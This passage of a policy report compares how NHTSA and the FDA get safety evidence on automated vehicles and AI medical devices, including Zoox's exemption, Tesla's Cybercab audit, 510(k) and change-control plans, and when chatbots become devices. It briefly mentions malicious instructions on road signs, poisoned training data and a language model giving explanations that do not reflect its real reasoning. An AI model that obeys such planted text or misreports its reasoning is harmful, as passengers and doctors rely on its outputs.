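Carrier Management (2026) adds that Zoox must keep its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where its vehicles run, and report inappropriate stops on the road. A lane departure or a robotaxi blocking an intersection can reveal a fault before there is a crash, but the standing order would not require a report of either.

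NHTSA can also change these terms without a new application. It sets the operating limits in documents called operational authorizations, which it can expand as the technology improves, or suspend. According to its exemption guidance, the agency will discuss conditions with the applicant beforehand and publish each authorization in the docket.

The bargain is weak because it depends on unusual hardware. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle has no brake pedal, among other things, not because software drives it. A company that puts the same software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no exemption, so it never has to make this case to NHTSA. The agency is rewriting the standards to suit vehicles without human controls. Once it finishes, exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red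 Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. That would remove a needless obstacle for manufacturers, but NHTSA would also lose its main way of getting evidence about an ADS before deployment, unless new driving standards replace it.

### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It did not use an exemption. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day.

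NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the case as an audit query, which examines how a company decided that its vehicle met federal safety standards. It covers an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA wants to see the technical data Tesla relied on and to learn how far Tesla's certification depends on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car that no human drives. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency had proposed in June 2026 to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for such cars. Companies must still meet the existing standard while the proposal is pending.

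*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which petitioned NHTSA and won approval. This difference greatly affects what NHTSA gets to see.

| | Zoox's exemption | Tesla's Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Company's legal position | The vehicle misses parts of eight standards but is equally safe overall | The car meets every standard that applies |
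| Evidence owed before paid rides | A detailed application and answers to NHTSA's questions | None beyond the company's own certification |
| Federal limit on numbers | 2,500 a year | None |
| Regular reports | Monthly operating reports, plus incidents | Crashes, under the standing order |
| How NHTSA can stop the service | Suspend or revoke the authorization | Establish a violation or a safety defect |

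Zoox once took Tesla's route, however, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its vehicle itself. NHTSA sent it a special order (compulsory questions to one company) and opened an audit query in March 2023. Inspectors examined two vehicles and reported several apparent violations in December 2024. Zoox then asked for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles, and NHTSA's *Certification* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in August 2025 after granting one. Zoox had to remove or cover its claims that the vehicle met all the standards, and NHTSA barred it from charging for rides. Zoox applied for the commercial exemption less than three weeks later.

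The Zoox audit lasted 29 months and covered 64 vehicles. If the Cybercab audit took as long, it would end in early 2029. An open audit does not prevent Tesla from adding cars. A manufacturer willing to defend its own reading of the standards can therefore get to market sooner, and disclose less, than one that applies for an exemption. But it takes the legal risk that NHTSA could make it recall the whole fleet.

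### Tests of how a car drives

NHTSA's planned rulemakings include one on assessing how automated driving systems perform (RIN 2127-AM99). Its listing in the regulatory agenda is not binding, and developers will have no federal driving test to pass until NHTSA completes a rule.

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that to develop the planned requirements, the agency would first ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", meaning what an automated vehicle must be able to do on the road, and tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. They had not yet settled on a list of tests, but these could cover construction zones and school buses, where Waymo's cars had recently failed. Waymo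 had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

Emergency scenes are another likely subject. On July 8, Morrison wrote to the industry about driverless cars that blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, calling this a "functional insufficiency". Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter. Zoox later recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA can thus treat poor driving as a defect without a specific standard, but companies have to work out for themselves how well their cars must drive.

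Writing a standard is hard because the Safety Act requires objective terms, so that a carmaker can know whether its vehicle passes. A test could specify a track, a dummy pedestrian stepping out at a set speed and the distance at which the car must stop. Two laboratories should then get the same result, but developers could tune their software to that scene, and it could still fail when a real pedestrian does something different. Varying the scenes would make such tuning harder but give manufacturers somewhat less of the certainty Morrison has promised them.

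To help develop the standards, NHTSA is funding a $5 million consortium called A2SCEND with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering society that defined the automation levels. The consortium is due to run for three years from mid-2026, ending about six months after the current presidential term. To meet its target, NHTSA would have to write the final rule before the consortium finished its work.

A finished standard would in practice require manufacturers to test, because they could not responsibly certify a car without checking whether it passed. Under self-certification, however, manufacturers keep their test records unless NHTSA asks for them, as it is now doing with the Cybercab.

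Under two other proposals, people outside the company would see more of the evidence. In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which applicants would submit independent assessments of their safety processes. A House committee's draft BUILD 250 Act, released in May 2026, would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under the draft, it would have to explain the validation testing and show that the vehicle was at least as safe as one with a human driver. Baker Donelson says that congressional efforts to update vehicle law for automated driving appear to have stalled.

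### How far up the supply chain NHTSA can go

A carmaker may not have all the relevant test data, especially if another company built the AI. NHTSA's July letter partly addressed this by defining "Tesla" to include contractors and consultants under the company's control who worked on testing. It also asked which supplier had designed or run each test. But an independent supplier's results could still fall outside the request if Tesla had never received them.

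NHTSA can then question the supplier itself. The Safety Act lets it demand answers from "any person", and it has used its powers on companies other than the large carmakers. In 2015, it began fining the air bag supplier Takata $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate fully with an investigation. In 2016, it sent a special order to Comma.ai, a start-up that planned to sell a device for adding driver assistance to ordinary cars. The founder, George Hotz, canceled the product instead of answering, so NHTSA got no data.

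Both companies made equipment for cars, while the developer of a general-purpose model may never have designed anything for a car. The words "any person" are still broad enough to include that developer. Under the *Morton Salt* test, the main issue in a dispute would be whether NHTSA's questions helped it carry out the Safety Act, which depends on what the model does in the vehicle.

NHTSA has an easier case when a model helps drive the car. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental system that turned camera images into a planned path for a car and was built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If a company deployed such a system on public roads, NHTSA could ask the model's developer how often the model misidentified pedestrians, what changed between versions and which failures the developer already knew about. The developer might object that the carmaker had adapted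 the model and was responsible for the finished product. That could affect who must carry out a recall, but the developer's own test results would still be relevant.

NHTSA could ask for much less about a voice assistant. Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its cars' assistant and said the chatbot would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla began installing xAI's Grok in 2025. Grok could not control the car at first, but Tesla later let it set navigation destinations. Even an assistant that controls nothing can distract a driver. In 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Tesla feature that let people play video games on the center screen while the car was moving, and Tesla agreed to disable it. The agency could similarly ask whether talking to a chatbot makes drivers look away from the road, or whether the assistant gives dangerous answers about warning lights.

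| Developer's test data | Model that helps drive | Cabin voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing pedestrians in fog | Relevant | Not relevant |
| Driver distraction | Relevant if a human must supervise | Relevant |
| Errors introduced by an update | Relevant | Relevant if they affect driving or the driver |
| Resistance to malicious instructions, such as text on a road sign | Relevant | Relevant if the assistant can operate the car |
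| Ability to help make a biological weapon | Not relevant | Not relevant |

Hacking is the one dangerous capability with a plausible link to NHTSA's work, even when the model isn't in a car. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep remotely. If an AI developer's tests found that its model could do the same to a car now on sale, NHTSA would have a good argument for demanding the results, because they would be evidence of a defect in the car. It could not use that argument to get the results of the developer's tests on hacking power grids or company networks.

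## FDA review of machine-learning medical devices before sale

The FDA gets a medical device maker's test results before the device goes on sale, while NHTSA usually gets a carmaker's only after something has gone wrong. A company that wants to sell software for spotting strokes on brain scans normally has to show the FDA that the software works before any hospital can buy it.

The FDA's power to demand this evidence comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and covers only medical devices. Software can be a device, depending mainly on its intended use, which is what its maker wants people to use it for. A company that sells a device without the required authorization risks seizure of the product, a court order to stop selling it, and criminal prosecution. The FDA can also impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustments for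 inflation.

The Act also requires reviewers to take the "least burdensome" approach, which means asking only for the minimum information they need to reach a decision. They cannot demand a large clinical trial if they can reach a decision without one.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, and most of these products need no premarket review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI devices. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers. Makers of devices in every class must follow general rules, including those on registration, reports of harm and quality systems (a company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products).

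Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate does not have to use AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

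A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker files a De Novo request. In 2018, the FDA used this route to authorize IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist's interpretation. The maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. Later makers can use the device as a predicate, but they have to meet the same controls, including any required tests.

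A Class III device generally needs premarket approval (PMA). The maker must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical studies, and cannot rely on the device's resemblance to an older product.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | Plan to monitor performance after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Usually optional |
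| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the FDA's controls | The FDA may require one for this type of device |
| PMA | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

The 510(k) route spares makers from repeating expensive studies on familiar technology, but the comparison with an older device limits how demanding the required evidence can be. If the FDA cleared the older device based on a small test with stored images, the next maker can reasonably argue that a similar test is enough. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one, and so on back through many years of products.

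If the test results in a 510(k) submission seem inadequate, FDA reviewers can put the submission on hold and send the maker a list of questions, which it normally has up to 180 days to answer. Sometimes the maker needs a new study to answer them adequately. The FDA does not order the study, but the company must either run it or give up selling the device.

### What goes into a submission

The 2025 draft contains the FDA's most detailed recommendations on what to submit for an AI device. A maker can take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The FDA had listed the final version among its lower-priority planned guidance, but on October 1, 2026, it made the document a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft is still a useful guide to what reviewers look for, because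 the FDA based it partly on its experience reviewing AI devices.

The maker's submission describes who will use the device, on which patients, in what setting and with what equipment, and how much of the work the software takes over from people. Reviewers judge every test against this intended use. Software that moves urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list needs different evidence from software that makes a diagnosis on its own.

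For both training and test data, the FDA asks where and when the maker collected them, how many patients they include, and how those patients compare with the people the device will be used on. These details matter because a model can learn a shortcut. If doctors at one clinic tend to photograph melanomas, but not harmless moles, next to a ruler, software trained on their photographs may learn to recognize the ruler. It would then do very well on photographs from that clinic and badly at a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

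Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the maker should keep the test data away from the developers. The FDA suggests that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. A maker that relies on foreign data has to explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Makers can delete duplicate or faulty records from the training data, but they should process the test data only as the finished device would in real use.

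The maker should also decide before the study begins how it will analyze the results and what counts as success. Otherwise it could adjust the software or the target until the device passed. AI engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model, but the FDA uses it to mean checking whether the device meets its requirements. The agency asks makers to avoid the engineers' usage in submissions.

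The maker scores the software against a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumor. When the standard is the opinion of doctors, the FDA asks how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had, how often they disagreed and how the maker settled disagreements. If two experts disagree about 15% of the scans, a maker that claims 98% accuracy needs to explain how it chose the correct answer for those scans.

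The FDA also asks for a description of the model, including its architecture, training methods and decision thresholds, that is detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. If the maker started from a pre-trained model, it should identify the pre-training data and explain how it obtained the model. This may be hard for a device maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model, since it may never have seen the pre-training data.

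An average can hide poor results in one group of patients, so the maker should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, test site and type of equipment. If the maker claims that the device works well in a particular subgroup, it needs enough patients in that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for a reasonable number of patients in it.

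The software's accuracy alone does not show how well doctors will do with it, because they might ignore correct warnings or trust wrong ones. Makers of software that helps doctors interpret medical images usually run a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software. Human-factors tests examine whether people can operate a device correctly, and the FDA recommends them when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm.

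The label should tell users that the device contains AI, what its output means, how it performed and what its known limits are. Even a simple field can cause problems if a hospital's records list a patient's self-reported sex while the software expects sex at birth. The FDA suggests, but does not require, a "model card", a short standard summary of such facts about the device.

Makers of devices that can connect to the internet also have to show that they can find and fix security flaws. For AI devices, the FDA's draft guidance also covers threats such as poisoned training data and images altered to fool the model, and recommends at least penetration tests and tests with malformed inputs. These tests check how well the device resists attacks, not whether its model could help someone attack other systems.

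### A worked example

Suppose a company submits software that detects a lung disease on chest X-rays. Its test set includes 200 patients who have the disease, and the software finds 180 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 90%.

Another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different result, so the company also reports a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson method is a common way to calculate one for a percentage:

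(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity (0.90), n is the number of patients (200), and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 85% to 93%.

A reviewer would compare the lower limit of the confidence interval with the goal the company set in advance. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis that uses only the measured figure. If the goal was 85%, the software barely passes, because its lower limit is 85.1%. If it had missed one more patient, the limit would have been 84.5% and the software would have failed. If the goal was 88%, the software fails even though its measured sensitivity is 90%.

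The reviewer would then look at subgroups. Suppose 40 of the patients had their X-rays taken on portable machines, and the software found 34 of those patients.

| Patients with the disease | Number | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Portable machine | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| Fixed machine | 160 | 146 | 91% | 86% to 95% |

The software might be worse on images from portable machines, or the six-point gap might be chance. Forty patients are too few to tell, because the data are compatible with software that misses anywhere from 7% to 29% of these patients.

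The reviewer would probably ask whether the company planned this comparison in advance, and whether the patients on portable machines were sicker or harder to diagnose. The six missed cases are also worth examining, because if five came from one hospital, that hospital's settings may be the cause. The company could also test more patients. If the device found 136 of 160 cases, sensitivity would still be 85%, but the interval would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

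If the weakness proved real, the company could warn users or exclude portable machines from the intended use. The FDA cautions that a warning alone may not be enough for a significant clinical risk. The company could also retrain the model, but it would need new test patients, because its developers would have used the old results to improve the software.

A reviewer would also ask about X-rays the software rejected. Many devices reject poor-quality images, and some of those may be difficult cases that the software would have got wrong. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error. If the software had rejected X-rays from ten more patients with the disease, sensitivity would be 180 out of 210, or 86%, and the interval would start at 80%.

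Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms. Software that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%. Suppose instead that software detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If a hospital used it on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had the disease, it would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 healthy people, so only about 16% of its alerts would be correct. That is acceptable if an alert only leads to a quick second look by a radiologist, but harder to justify if false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies.

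### Changing the software after authorization

The FDA authorizes the version of a device that it reviewed, but a company can improve an AI model whenever it gets better data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

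The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a further version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve;
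- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe examples of what a plan can and cannot cover.

| Device | A plan could cover | The maker needs a new submission for |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict something new |
| Skin-lesion software for clinicians | More smartphones that meet a minimum camera standard | Heat images, or use by patients themselves |

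Changes made under the plan have to stay within the device's intended use. They can be automatic, and they can apply to every customer or only to one hospital. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December version, before each update the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the update followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If so, it records its analysis in its quality system and releases the update. If not, it has to work out whether the change needs a new submission, which it usually does. A maker that departs from its plan can put its device in breach of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

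When another company uses the device as a predicate, the FDA requires it to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, the standard for comparison could gradually decline through updates the agency had never reviewed.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated its model under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Fibresolve had first come to market through a De Novo request. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the maker had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any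 subgroup it assessed.

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews a company's testing plan in advance but may not see the results before patients encounter the new version. The company keeps the records, and an inspector can ask for them. This arrangement is sensible for narrow, predictable changes with clear targets, but it works less well when nobody can specify beforehand what a retrained model might do differently.

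Few makers of AI devices have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), public information included a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a user notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Among plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and 30% provided for direct messages to customers.

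Another peer-reviewed study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a higher rate, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%). For both counts to be right, about two-thirds of the 43 plans would have to come from 2024, so the two research teams may have classified some devices differently.

Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some makers may have no use for a plan, which is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission. A company also has to know its future changes well enough to write tests for them.

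### How well makers have tested the authorized devices

The FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, the first of them in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most came through the 510(k) route. None appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

Researchers assessing how well makers tested these devices have to rely mainly on what the FDA and the makers publish. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (about 43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomized trial, the best way to learn whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

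The other makers may still have submitted evidence. Some devices only measure or sharpen an image, and a laboratory test may be enough for them. A maker may also have given the FDA a clinical study that it never published. But a hospital deciding whether to buy one of those 226 devices would have had little evidence to judge it by.

Demographic data are often missing too. Public summaries included patients' sex for 73 of the 168 devices in the 2024 sample, race or ethnicity for 26, and both for 22. Without these figures, outside researchers cannot check whether a device works equally well for different groups, or whether its maker tested it on them.

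*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had been the subject of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and they mostly affected devices without reported clinical validation.

The timing suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults. The link with missing clinical studies is weaker evidence, because devices differ in many other ways, including how many hospitals use them. The FDA also counts some software fixes as recalls, even when the device stays in use, and the fault may be unrelated to the AI.

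The FDA has answered some of these concerns. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who directs its device center, said that makers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population, MedTech Dive reported. Her statement on training data is firmer than the 2025 draft, which presents most of its advice on representative data as recommendations. The draft would also add more information about patients and test data to public summaries. But outsiders still cannot confirm from many of the summaries that makers have met the FDA's expectations.

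Industry groups worry more about delay. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they are sold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the aim of making these devices safe and effective, but warned that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber acknowledged that rules could be either too strict or too lax.

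Delaying a device can harm patients if the device catches disease that doctors miss, but the studies that would show whether it does are missing. The risk of delay is also no reason to withhold the age, sex and race of the test patients when the maker already has them.

### Reports of harm after sale

Testing before sale cannot reveal every problem, partly because conditions change afterward. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients, the model's accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. The FDA recommends that makers watch for such changes, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that type of device require one.

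Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes many of the reports in a database called MAUDE.

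These rules work better for mechanical failures, such as a broken pump, than for wrong predictions. If software misses a tumor, the patient may not learn of it for two years, and the doctor may blame the original scan or their own reading of it. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, while 148 contained too little information to tell.

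*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found only 943 reports for 823 devices over more than a decade, nearly all concerning a handful of products. Most of the devices may be safe, or their errors may go unrecognized. As with NHTSA's crash reports, nobody can calculate a rate, because makers do not have to publish how many patients their devices have assessed.

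There is disagreement over how much extra surveillance AI devices need. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that existing safety processes are enough for many of them, and that extra surveillance should focus mainly on devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This would save effort on software that always gives the same output for the same input, but even software that never changes can become less accurate when the patients or equipment it is used with change.

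Others want Congress to give the FDA more power. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress later told the FDA to assess its authority to monitor how AI devices perform after deployment. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure that performance. In late October 2026, a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

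### What the public can see

The public sees only a small part of what a maker submits. For most authorizations, the FDA posts a summary of the device and the evidence behind the decision. A 510(k) applicant usually writes its own summary, but it can instead promise to give safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, leaving out patient identities, trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

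The 2025 draft would narrow the gap between the agency's file and the public summary, but would not close it.

| Subject | What the FDA would get | What the public summary would include |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Enough detail to build an equivalent | The type of model and its limits |
| Training and test data | Sites, dates, exclusions, labeling methods and patient characteristics | Size, source and demographics, and how the maker kept test data separate |
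| Study design | The full protocol and statistical plan | No full protocol |
| PCCP | The whole plan | A general description |

Makers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a competitor with the full model description could copy the product. They have much less reason to withhold test results, since a table of sensitivity by age and scanner type would not help anyone rebuild the model. If makers published such tables in a standard form, hospitals could compare devices before buying one.

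## When a general-purpose chatbot becomes a medical device

A company that sells software for finding lung disease on chest X-rays has to show the FDA that the software works. A general-purpose chatbot may be able to identify the same disease on the same X-ray, but its developer normally sends the FDA nothing. The FDA can demand evidence about the chatbot only if the chatbot's intended use makes it a medical device.

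### How the FDA works out a maker's intent

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as, among other things, a machine or similar article "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Under 21 CFR 801.4, this means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling, so the FDA does not have to prove what executives privately thought. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, lists three kinds of evidence of this intent: the company's statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

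Those circumstances can include people using a product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that is not on its label or in its advertising. A disclaimer therefore helps a company but does not conclusively show its intent. Since 2021, under the regulation, if a device is already lawfully on the market, its maker's knowledge that doctors use it in a new way does not by itself show intent. The developer of a chatbot that never went through the FDA cannot rely on that protection.

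Suppose someone uploads a blood test showing an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7.2%. A chatbot that explains what HbA1c measures is giving general education. If it replies that the user has diabetes and should start taking metformin, it is giving a patient-specific diagnosis and treatment recommendation, which the 2024 briefing lists among the functions the FDA focuses on. One such reply would not make the chatbot a device, because device status depends on the maker's intent. Thousands of such replies that the company knew about and did not correct would be much better evidence of that intent.

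Generative AI makes intent harder to determine because its output can go beyond what the maker planned. The FDA gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarize a patient's visit to the doctor but could also invent a diagnosis that nobody raised.

### Wellness and decision-support software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The exclusions, listed in section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, include software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, wellness, and clinical decision support. The last two matter most for chatbots.

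The wellness exclusion covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It clearly covers a chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine, but not one that plans meals to treat a user's kidney disease. In 2024, Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personalized wellness recommendations. The company said the feature did not need a premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

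Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. It escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these conditions, as law-firm summaries by Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explain:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
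2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot that interprets X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how well it explains its answers. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third, even if unregulated software could lawfully give the same advice to a doctor.

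The fourth condition is awkward to apply to a language model, because the model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor can still check a recommendation against the patient's record and a cited guideline. A tool that links each recommendation to the passage that supports it therefore has a better claim to the exclusion than one that gives only a conclusion.

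Congress also gave the FDA a way to regain authority over decision-support software. If the agency finds that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can issue an order that makes the function a device again. It has no such power over wellness software.

### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions without a change in the statute. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

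Critics complained that the 2022 version of the decision-support guidance added conditions Congress never wrote. Under that version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation generally failed the third condition, because the FDA thought it directed the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, if guidelines recommend a single antibiotic for an infection, the software no longer has to add inferior alternatives to stay unregulated.

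Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the overall framework as intact but open to new kinds of output. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute sees a reversal of the 2022 position on two uses of software in radiology.

The wellness revision allows more wearable products to estimate measurements such as blood pressure without counting as medical devices, if their makers present the results only as wellness information. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that wellness software can still come under the FDA if its maker refers to diseases or suggests that people use it for clinical decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the day after the two revisions, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation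 of medical software. The withdrawal removed some advice on evidence, but device makers still have to supply the evidence.

These changes help companies selling tools to doctors more than companies offering chatbots to the public, because the decision-support exclusion still requires the user to be a health professional.

### The test applied to four products

| Product | Is it a device? | Who would have to submit evidence |
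|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with a medical disclaimer | Probably not | Nobody |
| Consumer health product from an AI company | Disputed | The AI company, if it is a device |
| Hospital tool built on a general-purpose model | Depends on what the tool does | The company that builds the tool |
| Chatbot offered as treatment for a mental illness | Yes | The company that offers the treatment |

In its 2024 briefing, the FDA wrote that developers generally do not intend foundation models, its term for models that can do many tasks, to be medical devices. Disclaimers and terms of use that forbid relying on a model for medical purposes support that view. Law360 reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's updated policy prohibited people from using its products for medical advice. But if a developer advertised its chatbot as a way to find out whether a mole is cancerous, a disclaimer would do little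 to support that view, and the developer itself would have to submit evidence.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The decision-support exclusion does not apply, because the users are patients. To avoid FDA regulation, OpenAI relies instead on the product's stated purpose, the wellness exclusion for some features, and the FDA's willingness to leave low-risk functions unregulated. If ChatGPT Health were a device, OpenAI would have to provide the evidence, since it makes both the product and the model.

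The same model can power hospital tools that fall into different legal categories. A tool that drafts insurance letters is administrative software. One that suggests treatments to doctors from published guidelines may qualify as decision support, while one that looks for strokes on brain scans is a device. The company that turns the model into a stroke detector has to submit the evidence, even if another company built the model.

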